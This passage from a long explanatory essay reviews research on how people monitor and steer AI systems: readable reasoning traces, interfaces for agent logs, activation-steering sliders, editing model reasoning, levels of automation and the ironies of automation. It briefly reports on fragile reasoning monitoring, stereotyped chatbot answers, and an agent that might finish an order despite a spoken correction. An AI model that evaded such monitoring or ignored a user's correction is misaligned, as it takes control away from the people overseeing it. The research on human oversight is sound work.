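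According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper warning that this kind of monitoring, though valuable, was "fragile". Safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about other companies going further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. No interface could then display those steps, and users would have to rely on the record of actions and the results.

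### Noticing a choice and judging it

Even an accurate display helps only if the user notices the part that matters and can judge it. Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024) treat these as separate problems in *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, a working draft. An AI system makes many choices on the user's behalf, such as which facts to leave out of a summary. Design guidelines often recommend easy ways to dismiss or change a choice, but people can't use them on a choice they haven't noticed. Even if they notice it, they may lack the context to judge it. Glassman and colleagues call an interface *AI-resilient* if it helps people notice and judge the AI's choices without much extra work.

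When Glassman searched Google for the chance of having fraternal twins at different ages, an AI-generated answer gave rates between 5.1% and 6.9% for women over 35 and named its source. The rates seemed high to her, but she had expected older mothers to have more twins. A second answer further down the page seemed to confirm these figures, but both answers came from the same website.

Glassman opened the source and found that the figures covered only women who had used assisted reproduction, where doctors often transfer several embryos at once. Both answers had left out the table's row for women under 35, whose rate was even higher. The figures on the results page were correct, and Glassman had found them odd, but she couldn't judge them because the page didn't indicate what was missing. The second answer also made the first look more reliable.

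A search about folate in pregnancy went better because two answers on the results page recommended doses that differed by a factor of ten. The contradiction led the user to open both sources, where she learned that one dose applied only to higher-risk pregnancies. She hadn't known that recommendations differed, so she couldn't have asked about it. A product could do this deliberately by showing answers from two sources when they disagree.

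File names in Claude Code mostly help users notice when the agent makes a wrong choice. A programmer who knows the code can judge at a glance whether the agent should be reading a file about refunds, but a newcomer learns little from the same name. If only the number of files is shown, neither of them can notice a wrong choice. With the effort setting, many users noticed that the work had got worse but couldn't tell whether the cause was the model, the setting or their own prompts.

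Making details available on request doesn't solve this, because the user has to know when to ask. Glassman and colleagues describe maps of large document collections that show each document as a dot, with similar ones close together. Hovering over a dot reveals the text, but nothing marks the dots the software has misplaced. Finding two documents that belong together is like playing the card-matching game Memory. Verbose mode in Claude Code has a similar weakness. It shows which files the agent read, but the summary "Read 3 files" gives the user no reason to look.

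They propose a design that they believe solves both problems. Instead of summarising a document, the software leaves every word in place and fades the ones it rates as less important. Readers can go faster by following the darker words, and they can still read anything that matters to them that the software has faded. A coding agent could similarly show routine file names in grey. Cherny's point about terminals is an obstacle here, since some of them don't display colours properly.

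### Finding facts in an agent's record

Agents that run for hours leave records too long for most people to read in full. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) built an interface that draws each agent as a worker at a desk in an office and sorts its record into several views, including a timeline that separates reasoning from tool use. They tested whether the interface helped people find things.

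An agent carried out two research tasks, twice each: training a program to classify medical images, and improving the instructions for a model that answers medical questions. Eight participants then each examined one record from each task, one in AgentGUI and the other in the agent's own dashboard. Half of them started with AgentGUI. For each record, they answered questions about what the agent had done, how long it had spent, which files it had produced and what had gone wrong. Both interfaces contained the same categories of information, so any difference came from how they presented it.

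Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, 38% less than the 145 seconds they took with the dashboard. They answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard. Without one person's score of 50%, the dashboard average would be about 84%.

Zhao and colleagues report p = 0.023 for the difference in time. If the interface made no difference and each of the eight participants was equally likely to be faster with either one, a gap at least this large would appear in six of the 2^8 = 256 possible combinations of who was faster with which interface. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the participants were few and had similar backgrounds, so the benefit could be much larger or smaller for other people.

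The experiment also gave participants questions to answer, whereas someone supervising an agent has to notice problems, such as a missing output file, without being prompted. Participants didn't have to correct an agent either, and Zhao and colleagues leave experiments with people steering agents live to future work. Participants reported less effort and frustration with AgentGUI, which might leave them more attention for catching mistakes or might just make them more confident that there were none.

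A second experiment did test correction by software. Agents had to produce 15 files from an invented patient's medical records, and a larger model acting as a manager audited the work if the agent hadn't finished. In 50 runs for each of four agent sizes, one audit raised the completion rate at every size. The largest gain was from 44% to 78%, while the largest agent improved from 92% to 98%. The scoring checked only whether the files existed. Where the gain was largest, many files were missing because the agent had tried to save them where it had no permission to write, a fault that takes little judgement to recognise.

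Glassman and colleagues are wary of adding a second AI system to check the first. The second system may catch more problems, but the user must then check its choices too. For example, if it marks a job as solved because all 15 files are there, someone still has to open them and check the contents.

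## Telling a model what is wanted

Someone who finds a fault in a model's work still has to tell the model what to do instead. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter to their landlord about a broken boiler, and the draft is too apologetic. The tenant could type "make it firmer" or delete the sentence "I'm so sorry to trouble you again". If the product had a slider for how apologetic the letter sounds, they could lower it.

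Typing a request, or *prompting*, lets the tenant convey anything they can put into words, including facts, such as that the heating has been off since Tuesday and a baby lives in the flat. It is a poor way to specify degree, because "a bit firmer" doesn't say how much firmer, and it depends on the tenant knowing what to ask for. Selecting and editing part of the result is *direct manipulation*, like brushing the stranger out of the beach photograph. It is precise, but slow when every sentence needs fixing. A slider lets the tenant change the whole letter by a chosen amount without describing the change. But it adjusts only the properties the interface offers, and the tenant can't use it to add facts.

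### Why small changes in wording matter

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next token from all the text before it. Changing one word of a request shifts those probabilities, usually slightly. If the shift changes an early token, the model continues from a different beginning, and the two versions can differ more with every sentence. For example, a letter that opens "I am writing to give notice" will end differently from one that opens "I am writing to ask".

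A word can also have associations the user didn't intend. If the firm letters in the training data often threatened legal action, the tenant's letter may include a threat they never wanted. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) imagine a woman on a low income who asks a chatbot for a restaurant because she wants to treat herself. It recommends one with a Michelin star. Her request was accurate, but she left out her budget because she took it for granted.

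Chance makes image models harder to direct. Most of them start each picture from random noise, so the same prompt can produce different pictures. A user who changes one word and gets a better picture can't tell whether the word or the noise made the difference.

### What a model can produce and what people can get

A model may be able to produce exactly what someone wants without that person being able to get it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two. *Producibility* is the range and quality of what a model can generate. *Steerability* is how well people with a particular goal can guide the model to the best result it is capable of. They split a user's total shortfall into two gaps:

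best possible − obtained = (best possible − best the model can make) + (best the model can make − obtained)

If a user would score the ideal picture 10 and the model's best picture 9, the producibility gap is 1. If the user ends up with a picture they score 5, the steerability gap is 4. A more capable model could close only the producibility gap. Steerability isn't enough by itself either, since a program that could draw only one picture would have no steerability gap but would be nearly useless.

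Measuring the second gap is difficult because researchers rarely know what a user wants or whether the model can make it. Vafa and colleagues solved both problems by having a model generate a picture, showing it to a person, and asking them to get the same model to recreate it. The model could produce the picture, since it had just done so. Each person had five attempts and saw the result of each prompt before writing the next. The study covered ten image models, 554 goal pictures and 277 people, and other people rated the results.

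The raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory and were very satisfied with only 10%. Revising the prompt helped little. The fifth picture was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, when chance would give 50%. Poor descriptions don't explain all of the failures. Raters judged that 54% of the first prompts, and 62% of the fifth, described the goal picture better than they described the picture the model had made from them.

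People's best attempts were still better than their first ones, which might mean they were learning how the model responds. To check, Vafa and colleagues gave a language model each person's first prompt and asked it to reword the prompt without seeing the goal or any result. With the same number of attempts as people had, these blind rewrites achieved 52% of the human improvement, and with 20 attempts they achieved 87%. Much of the human improvement may therefore come from having several tries rather than from skill at prompting. The test doesn't separate the effect of new wording from the effect of new random noise.

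A smaller study with five language models gave similar results. People saw a news headline and a restyled version, and had to get the model to produce the restyled version without using any of its new words themselves. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and the last attempt was better than the first only about half the time.

Recreating a particular picture is harder than most everyday tasks. Someone who needs a drawing of a cat for a slide will accept many different drawings. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may follow prompts more closely. But the ten models performed similarly, and larger models in the same family did only slightly better, so making models more capable had not improved steerability much.

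### Choosing pictures instead of rewriting prompts

Vafa and colleagues then tried a different way of steering. The user typed one prompt, and the software repeatedly offered two variations of the current picture. The user picked one or kept the current picture. In the simplest version, the software made the variations by randomly changing the numbers from which the model generates a picture. A second version had learned from simulated users when to offer large changes and when to offer small ones. Five hundred people took part, using an older image model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some goals were ordinary captioned scenes, and others were abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe.

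| Way of steering | Last picture closer than first: scenes | Last picture closer than first: tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| Choosing random variations | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Choosing learned variations | 74.2% | 70.7% |

Learned variations increased similarity by more than twice as much, on average, as rewriting prompts did. People who can't describe the difference between two tile patterns can still see which one is closer to the goal.

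Choosing had one advantage in this comparison, because users could keep a good picture when both suggestions were worse, whereas each new prompt replaced the last picture with one that might be worse. An undo button for prompts might have narrowed the difference. The software that measured similarity also used the same score that the simulated users had maximised during training, which may overstate how well the learned version did.

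### Sliders that change a model's internal state

As a model processes text, it represents the text at each stage of the calculation as a list of thousands of numbers, its internal state. *Activation steering* changes these numbers directly while the model writes. To build a formality slider, a developer would:

1. Run formal and casual letters through the model and record its internal state for each.
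2. Find the direction, *v*, that leads from the casual states to the formal ones. One method subtracts the average casual state from the average formal one and scales the result to length 1. Another trains a *probe*, a simple classifier that tells the two groups apart, and uses its weights.
3. Replace the state *h* with *h* + α*v* at each token the model writes. The slider sets α. Zero changes nothing, and a negative value makes the letter more casual.

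An imaginary model has a state made up of only two numbers. Its state averages (5, 4) for formal letters and (1, 1) for casual ones. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives *v* = (0.8, 0.6). The state for the letter in progress is *h* = (1, 2), and the next word is either "Dear" or "Hi". The score for "Dear" is the first number in the state, *x*, the score for "Hi" is always 2, and the chance of "Dear" is e^x / (e^x + e^2).

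| α | *h* + α*v* | Chance of "Dear" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 27% |
| 1 | (1.8, 2.6) | 45% |
| 5 | (5, 5) | 95% |
| 20 | (17, 14) | over 99.9% |

The first step of the slider adds 18 percentage points, while the fifteen steps from 5 to 20 together add fewer than five points. The second number also rises. If that number controls length, the slider makes letters longer as well as more formal, because the formal examples happened to be longer.

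At α = 20 the addition is about nine times as long as the original state, whose length was about 2.2. A different letter, with the state (2, 1), would end up at (18, 13), almost the same place as (17, 14). The difference between a complaint about a boiler and an invitation to a party is now tiny compared with the addition. In a real model the text then drifts off topic or becomes incoherent.

Bo and colleagues tested strengths from −30 to 30 on five small open models. The preference in each model's text followed the setting closely within a range that differed from model to model. Outside that range, the quality of the text fell faster than the preference grew. Their slider ran from −100 to 100, but they mapped those numbers onto the safe range so users couldn't push the model too far. The method also requires access to a model's internal state, so customers of a closed commercial model can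 have such a slider only if the company provides it.

### Measuring the side effects

Moving a slider often changes more than its label describes, and researchers have begun to measure how much more. *CorrSteer* (2025) measures the share of changed answers that became wrong. If steering changes 20 answers on a test and 5 of them become wrong, the ratio is 0.25. This measure only works for questions with right answers, so it can't be used for tasks like writing a letter. The test suite in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares the steered model with the original at each steering strength, and covers fluency, general ability, and safety and reliability.

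*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how steering one behaviour affects others, using a list of 67 behaviours and three open models. An initial check found that steering significantly shifted the intended behaviour in the expected direction for 52 of the 67 in two of the models and for 47 in the third. A designer who chose a property from the list without testing it would therefore quite often have built a slider that didn't reliably change that property as intended.

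Software may be able to detect a failing slider early. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes a classifier trained on 1.4 million steered texts covering 150 concepts. It uses the model's internal state during the first few tokens to predict whether steering will work. It scored about 0.7 on concepts that weren't in its training data, on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is too unreliable to trust by itself, but good enough to speed up the search for a suitable strength.

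### People using the controls

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues gave 19 people a chatbot with a panel beside it. The panel showed the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, which probes read from the internal state of Llama 2, an open model. Users could override each estimate and get a new answer. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over whole conversations, they were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

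The panel helped people work out why they were getting unsuitable answers. The chatbot kept advising one man to wear dresses, and he could see from the panel that it had classified him as a woman. The controls also exposed stereotypes. When he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male. Participants wanted both the display and the controls, but most of them had a background in science or technology.

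Chen and colleagues also found that the directions that were best for reading the model's estimate were less reliable for changing it than a separate set trained for control. In tests on 30 questions per attribute, the directions trained for reading changed the answers as intended in 80% to 93% of cases, depending on the attribute, and those trained for control did so in 93% to 100%.

Bo and colleagues compared ordinary prompting with three kinds of steering in a study where fourteen people planned gifts, trips and meals with a chatbot. One design had a slider, another asked users to choose between pairs of answers before the conversation began, and a third adjusted itself according to how satisfied users' messages sounded. Participants had rated their preferences beforehand, for example from cheap to luxurious. The correlation between those ratings and the chatbot's suggestions was 0.46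 with the slider and 0.59 with the paired choices, but only 0.11 with prompting. These figures pool many replies from a few people, so they are less certain than they look.

Even so, participants didn't feel significantly more in control or more satisfied with any of the steered designs. They disagreed about how much control they wanted. Some valued the slider for the control it gave them, while others liked the self-adjusting version because they could just talk and leave the rest to the software. One person felt judged by what that version had inferred about them.

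In these two studies, the researchers chose which properties the sliders covered. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) instead derives its sliders from variation among the model's own drafts. It generates 30 drafts for a request, finds up to three directions in which the model's internal states vary most across them, and has another model name each direction. For an urgent message about a crashed server, the sliders were "Urgency", "Formality" and "Directness".

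Sixteen people revised five texts with the sliders and the same five by prompting. They took an average of 3.2 minutes per text with the sliders and 5.7 with prompts, and their median effort rating on a seven-point scale was 2 with the sliders and 6 with prompts. They felt equally successful with both. All 16 said the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, but 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. One participant wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable but had no word for this until they found a slider named "Dissonance".

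Saving effort didn't clearly make participants feel more in control, since nine felt more in control with the sliders and seven with prompts. They split evenly over which they would use for their own writing. They were also unsure whether the sliders changed only what the labels described, and 13 of the 16 checked the results in a view that marked every changed word. Samples this small could easily miss a moderate difference in how much control people feel, but the results suggest that designers shouldn't treat saved effort as evidence that people feel in control.

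### Editing the model's reasoning

A product that displays a model's reasoning could also let users correct that reasoning. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, a tool that splits the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 into a tree of short boxes. Users can add, edit or delete boxes before the model writes its answer. Hippo also pauses when the reasoning depends on something only the user knows, such as their holiday budget. An early version paused at every box, which demanded too much attention from users.

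Sixteen people used Hippo for one personal dilemma and an editable page of plain reasoning text for another. They rated their control over the reasoning significantly higher with Hippo (5.75 out of 7) than with the plain text (4.19). Both versions allowed editing, but one participant said they didn't know where to start with the plain text. Even in Hippo, people rarely changed anything unless the software asked them a question, so the added control seems to have come largely from being asked at the right point. Satisfaction with the final answers didn't differ significantly between the two versions, and one participant thought that a model that had to check with them so often couldn't be very good.

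Editing can also let people correct a relation that is hard to put into words. In *CogInstrument* (2026), which shows the reasoning behind a plan as a diagram, one participant resolved a conflict by changing a link between two considerations from "constraint" to "support".

An edit is useful only if the model acts on it. *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common problem in which a model apologises for a mistake the user points out, then makes it again. *Co-FactChecker* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. A conversation can only add text, so the faulty step stays in the text the model works from, whereas an edit can remove it. Assuming that a faulty step keeps some influence for as long as it remains in the text, the paper proves that editing can achieve a lower error than any amount of further conversation.

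The experiments only weakly support the claim that editing a model's reasoning works better than conversation. A second model with access to the published fact-check stood in for the expert, and software turned its feedback on the first model's fact-check into edits of that model's reasoning. On two sets of claims, editing scored 0.28 and 0.32 for correct verdicts, against 0.24 and 0.28 for conversation. Both differences could be due to chance, and the advantage shrank with a larger model. People who tried both methods did prefer editing.

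Changing one line may also leave its consequences in place. In an experiment from *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), small models managed files, some of which were locked. The researchers changed a statement about a file in the model's finished reasoning, for example from locked to unlocked, but this changed whether the model moved the file in only one case. In one edited text, the file was described as unlocked, but a later line still contained an instruction not to touch it, and the model followed that instruction. An edit made before the model had drawn its conclusions might have worked better.

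Zhou and colleagues also found that when users corrected one step of a solution, the model repeated the old, wrong steps that had followed it. Their software deletes most of what came after the edit, highlights the correction, and has a model rewrite what remains as a new prompt. On science and mathematics problems, they report over 25% more successful corrections than with conversation, using about 40% fewer tokens. In products that show only a summary of the reasoning, editing the summary would not change the original reasoning.

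### Combining words with other controls

Language lets people ask for things that no designer has put on a menu. For example, a tenant can ask for a polite letter to the landlord that also makes clear to the housing office, which will get a copy, that this is the third complaint. A set of sliders is unlikely to cover that request. One of Mallavarapu and Gu's participants preferred prompting because "I have the freedom to explain what exactly I want".

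This is a good argument against replacing prompts with sliders, but a product can offer both, and several participants asked for a mixture. Mallavarapu and Gu had told them to rely on the sliders, so the study doesn't show how well the two work together. But participants could name a new property, which the software turned into a slider, and five did so.

People can also steer a model by editing a written description of its internal state. In *VERS* (2026), software writes the description, someone edits it, and the software converts the difference into a change to the state. *VERS* tested this on models solving problems, with edits that added or removed doubt. At points where the model ordinarily began its next paragraph with doubt 8.8% of the time, an edit that added doubt raised this to 35.1%. At points where it ordinarily did so 96.5% of the time, an edit telling it to continue lowered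 this to 74.2%. Both edits moved the model in the intended direction, but most of the time the next paragraph began as it would have without them.

In Bo and colleagues' study, people could still type requests while a steering setting was active. When the paired choices wrongly led to cheap gifts, one participant corrected this by asking for "reputable or designer options". This worked partly because the researchers had picked a model that still responded to prompts while steered. When they added a preference about cost to the prompts of five steered models, only that one changed its suggestions significantly. With the other four, typing a request for something more expensive might have had little effect until the person also found the slider.

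## Systems that replace the person and systems the person directs

Prompts, sliders and editable reasoning are useful only to someone who takes part in the work. But a designer may want software to do a whole task without the person who used to do it. In such a *replacement-oriented system*, controls seem unimportant until a result is wrong and somebody has to step in. Decades before coding agents existed, researchers were arguing about how much work software should take over.

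### Maes, Shneiderman and the software agent

In early 1997, computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated the question in public. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts. Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, argued for *software agents*, programs that learn a user's habits and interests, take the initiative, and keep running while the user does something else. One of her group's agents read ahead through the links on a web page and pointed out pages the user might like. Another traded second-hand goods. Its owner could tell it to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept no less than $9, and wait until near the end of two months to lower the price, then leave it to bargain with other people's agents.

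Maes thought people would have to delegate more as computers connected them to a vast, constantly changing network. Most new users had no training, and everyone had more to keep track of. "We cannot just add more and more sliders and buttons," she said.

Ben Shneiderman wanted people to see the possibilities and choose for themselves. His FilmFinder showed 1,500 films as dots, arranged by year and popularity, and the display changed within a tenth of a second when someone moved a slider for running time. He had also plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how many days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. Some dots formed a line that looked like a bug in the program, but when the researchers clicked on them, they found drug cases from one county, all from the same day. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate patterns like that.

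Maes and Shneiderman were closer than the title suggests. Maes said that agents complemented a good interface and that users must be able to bypass the agents. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software as long as it stayed "below the table". For example, an engine adjusts itself to temperature and fuel mixture, but the driver still gets a predictable response from the pedal.

Maes and Shneiderman disagreed more about tasks whose details the user can't predict. Maes compared an agent to a car mechanic. She didn't know how the mechanic would fix her car, and she was happy to give up control over the details if the job turned out more or less right. Shneiderman feared that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents would lead people to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators were responsible for. He also pointed to cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators who are unsure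 what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even if it could have helped.

Maes limited her argument to uses where mistakes do little harm, such as recommending a dull web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. A coding agent that can delete files is outside that limit. Her case for delegating still applies, since programmers also have more work than they can do by hand, but they can't be as relaxed about the agent's mistakes.

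In his later essay *Human-Centered AI* (Issues in Science and Technology), Shneiderman granted that both views had value but said that starting from machine autonomy was dangerous. He gave the example of an older person who needs help clearing plates after dinner. A conventional AI designer might build a robot to carry them to the dishwasher. Shneiderman would build a small dishwasher into the table, so the person could slide the plates in and have them ready for the next meal. His design keeps the person active, but it doesn't help someone who can't lift a plate. That person might have more control over their evening with the robot.

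In *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, a review of Shneiderman's book, Taylor (2022) also thought he was too quick to prefer tools to robots. She designs robots for hospitals, and pointed out that some robots can do things people physically can't. But her example, a surgical robot that works through very small incisions, has a surgeon at the controls, which shows that a robot can also be a tool someone directs.

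### Ten levels of automation

Shneiderman blamed much of the enthusiasm for autonomy on a list that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978, while studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published the best-known version in 2000. Applied to software that answers invitations by email, its ten levels look like this:

| Level | What the computer does | With an invitation |
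|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | You write the reply |
| 2 | Offers every option | It lists all the standard replies |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It picks out three |
| 4 | Suggests one | It drafts one reply |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It sends the draft when you agree |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | It sends the draft in 30 seconds unless you cancel |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It replies and shows you a copy |
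| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | It replies and keeps a copy you can look up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | It replies and tells you when it rates the event as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It replies and you never hear about it |

At each step up, the person loses some control over what happens or some knowledge of it. Engineers later used similar scales for other machines, including the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels of driving automation. Sheridan was surprised by how seriously people took his list.

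The list combines abilities that designers can separate. From level 7 upwards, the computer always acts without asking, and the levels differ only in what it tells the person. Someone at level 7 who sees that the software has accepted the wrong invitation can write again and apologise, while someone at level 10 finds out after the event, when the host asks about their absence. The levels also leave out whether anyone can undo the action. Software that moves a message to the wrong folder and reports it is at level 7, but it does less lasting damage than level 5 software that asks permission to delete the message forever and gets a careless "yes".

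Parasuraman and colleagues refined the scheme by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, an email program could sort every invitation automatically but leave the user to answer them.

### Can automation and control both be high?

Shneiderman replaced the single line between human control and automation with two axes, one for each. Clocks and mousetraps are low on both. Playing the piano is high on control and low on automation, and people like it that way because they want to master the skill. He is most interested in systems that are high on both.

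He illustrated the framework with devices that give pain medicine to hospital patients. A simple drip delivers a fixed dose, so it is low on both axes. A more automated device could choose doses based on the time of day and the patient's body signals, but its sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A third design lets the patient squeeze a trigger for more medicine, then typically blocks another dose for six to ten minutes. In the design he favours, the patient squeezes the trigger and software chooses a suitable dose from medical data. The patient also gets an explanation of the device's limits, and a hospital control centre monitors hundreds of devices for failures.

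One objection is that either the person or the machine makes any single decision, such as the size of the next dose. In Shneiderman's favoured design, the patient decides when to ask for medicine, but the software sets the dose. In an article in The Next Web (2022), he told the technology blog TechTalks that designers can automate some tasks heavily and keep human control high for creative tasks and personal preferences. That sounds like dividing decisions between the person and the machine, which the old scale already allowed.

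The objection is correct about single decisions, but people usually care about the combined result of many. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands, while the person chooses what to photograph and when. The screen previews the picture, so if the camera focuses on a bush in front of their friend, they can tap the friend's face to change the focus. The camera makes most of the decisions, yet the person is more likely to get the picture they wanted than if they had made them all.

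Shneiderman's older autofocus camera did much worse with the same kind of automation. Someone used it to photograph one of the 1997 debates without knowing that it focused on a small area at the centre of the frame. It kept focusing on a poster behind the speakers, and nearly all the slides were unusable. Shneiderman thought he should have explained the camera, and that the manufacturer might share the blame for providing too little feedback. The phone's preview and tap to refocus would have saved the pictures without reducing the automation.

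An airbag can't combine high automation with high human control because it inflates too fast for anyone to approve it. People can control it only beforehand. For example, in cars that allow it, a parent can switch off the passenger airbag before fitting a child seat.

A coding agent is harder to classify. Suppose a programmer asks one to add gift cards to an online shop. It names a hundred variables, decides where to store the balances, and sets the cards to expire after a year. The programmer is happy to leave the names to the agent but would have wanted to set the expiry date. A camera's designers know which choices photographers care about because people have been taking similar pictures for generations, but nobody can list the choices that will matter in every piece of software. The agent may therefore make an important choice without asking. The programmer can have high control on one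 project and low control on the next, even with the same agent and settings.

The National Academies' *Ensuring human control over AI infused systems* (2022) recommends letting people choose how much control to keep for each task. A driver does this by setting the temperature and leaving the car to maintain it. A programmer could do it by approving the data design and then switching on auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, checks each action. The programmer gives up many small decisions this way but can still keep most of their control if they have picked the right large decisions to make themselves and can undo the rest.

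The two axes therefore improve on the single line because they let a designer ask which decisions the person needs to make. But Shneiderman left objective measures of control and autonomy to future research, so calling a product "high" on both is still a matter of judgement.

### The ironies of automation

Shneiderman also left open how people would keep the skills they need when automation fails, and how they would stay alert with little to do. These problems were familiar by the early 1980s. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs in which operators had great responsibility but hardly any work.

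In *Ironies of Automation*, published the same year, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation can make the human part of a job harder and more important, though engineers expect the opposite. Suppose a programmer used to fix fifty bugs a month, two of them difficult, and an agent now fixes the other forty-eight. The programmer still has to fix the two difficult ones, but without the practice and familiarity with the code that came from fixing the rest. They also have to understand the agent well enough to notice when it gets an easy one wrong.

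In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) examined how these warnings had held up after forty years. She cites a study of 26 airline accidents between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing and working with it correctly. People who only watch a system tend to lose track of the situation, partly because displays are poor and partly because watching is less engaging than doing. Automation may also reduce their workload for hours and then increase it at the worst moment.

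Endsley calls one consequence the *automation conundrum*. The more automation does and the more reliable it is, the less likely its supervisors are to have the information they need and be able to take over. A manufacturer could therefore halve the number of failures and still leave people worse at handling those that remain. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much damage the remaining failures do. Her colleague Christopher Wickens describes a similar *lumberjack effect*, in which automation improves routine performance but can make the outcome more catastrophic when something unusual happens.

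AI adds to these problems because people find it hard to form an accurate idea of how a learned system works, and an update can make that idea wrong. They also tend to start from the AI's recommendation and look for reasons to agree or disagree with it, so their check isn't independent. Fluent language makes it even harder to judge how much to trust an answer.

People who have lost track of a situation often don't know it. Endsley reviewed 37 studies and found that people's ratings of their own understanding barely correlated with their scores on objective measures. In a survey of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46% believed Autopilot had improved their awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. Both can be true, since a driver who isn't steering has more time to look around and more opportunity to daydream. But a driver who overestimates their awareness won't know when to pay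 more attention.

One of Endsley's ironies, that AI is not yet intelligent enough for many of the jobs people give it, is now dated. She described ChatGPT as only able to rephrase its data and predict likely words, but coding agents can now do long pieces of work. Her other warnings don't depend on AI being weak, and the automation conundrum predicts more trouble as AI improves. However, much of her evidence comes from pilots and drivers, who may have only seconds to react. A programmer who reviews an agent's work the next morning has time to catch up, so losing skill may be a bigger problem for programmers than losing awareness.

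In 1997, Maes responded to the concern about loss of skill by admitting that people who never fix their cars don't learn how to, but she didn't mind as long as she could always call someone who knew how. That relies on mechanics who keep practising, so it doesn't work if the person everybody expects to call when the software fails has stopped practising.

### Models that listen while they work

*Interaction Models*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in May 2026, argued that people often drop out of the work because "the interface has no room for them", rather than because the software no longer needs them. In most real work, the company wrote, users can't specify everything at the start and walk away. But an ordinary model takes nothing in while the user is still typing or talking. Once it starts answering, it takes in nothing new until it finishes or the user interrupts it.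 The company compared this to trying to settle a serious disagreement by email.

Its alternative divides time into 200-millisecond slices. The model takes in a slice of sound, video or text, produces a slice of output, and repeats, so it can listen while it speaks. Silence and interruptions are part of its input. In most voice products, a separate, simpler program predicts when the user has finished speaking. That program responds only to sound, so someone who asks such a product to count their push-ups may hear "Sure thing!" and then nothing, because nobody speaks again to prompt it.

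An interaction model that has to respond five times a second has little time to reason, so for harder work it sends the whole conversation to a second model, which reasons and uses tools in the background. Meanwhile, the interaction model keeps talking to the user, takes new instructions, and brings in the second model's results when they fit the conversation.

The design draws on both sides of the 1997 debate. Users can ask it to speak up when they make a mistake, which gives it the initiative Maes wanted, and it comes close to the immediate feedback of Shneiderman's FilmFinder. But Shneiderman argued in the debate that speaking uses short-term and working memory, while people can move a hand and solve a problem at the same time. Someone who has to direct a model by talking to it may therefore have less attention left for deciding what it should do.

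The company compared its model, TML-Interaction-Small, with competing voice models. These are some of its results against OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, which can answer with minimal reasoning or take longer to think:

| Measure | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-Realtime-2, minimal reasoning | GPT-Realtime-2, extra-high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before responding | 0.40 s | 1.18 s | 1.63 s |
| Handling interruptions and other speech (average score) | 77.8 | 46.8 | 47.8 |
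| Spoken conversation test of intelligence and instruction following | 43.4% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Following written instructions | 89.7% | 89.6% | 95.2% |

The new model was much better at timing. It matched or beat the fast version of its competitor at following instructions but did worse than the version that uses longer reasoning. The company reported these results itself, and SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that only selected partners were getting access to the preview.

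The tests show that the model notices an interruption and responds at about the right moment, which is necessary but not sufficient for steering by voice. The interruption test plays recorded audio to the model, so the "user" never sees a bad result, decides what is wrong with it, or tries again. None of the published measures shows whether a correction reaches the background model in time to change its work, or whether people end up with results closer to what they wanted. A user who says "wait, not that supplier" could get an instant "okay" while the background model completes the order.

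Thinking Machines also quoted evidence against its own view, from another developer's *model card* (a document describing a model's abilities and limits). That developer, which Thinking Machines didn't name, had found the benefits of its model "less clear" when people used it interactively at the keyboard. Some found it too slow and got less out of it. Long autonomous runs brought out more of its coding ability.

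This is a good reason to let a slow model work alone. A programmer who has to wait several minutes for each reply will get more done by giving it a long task and coming back later. But the passage gives no figures, and the slowness may be the main problem. The passage also concerns what the model can produce, which Vafa and colleagues distinguished from how reliably people can get the result they want. An autonomous run might produce better code but still make gift cards expire when they shouldn't. If Thinking Machines is right, a fast model that stays in touch with the user could collect that correction while a slower one does the programming, though Thinking Machines didn't test this.

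### Working alone and working with a person

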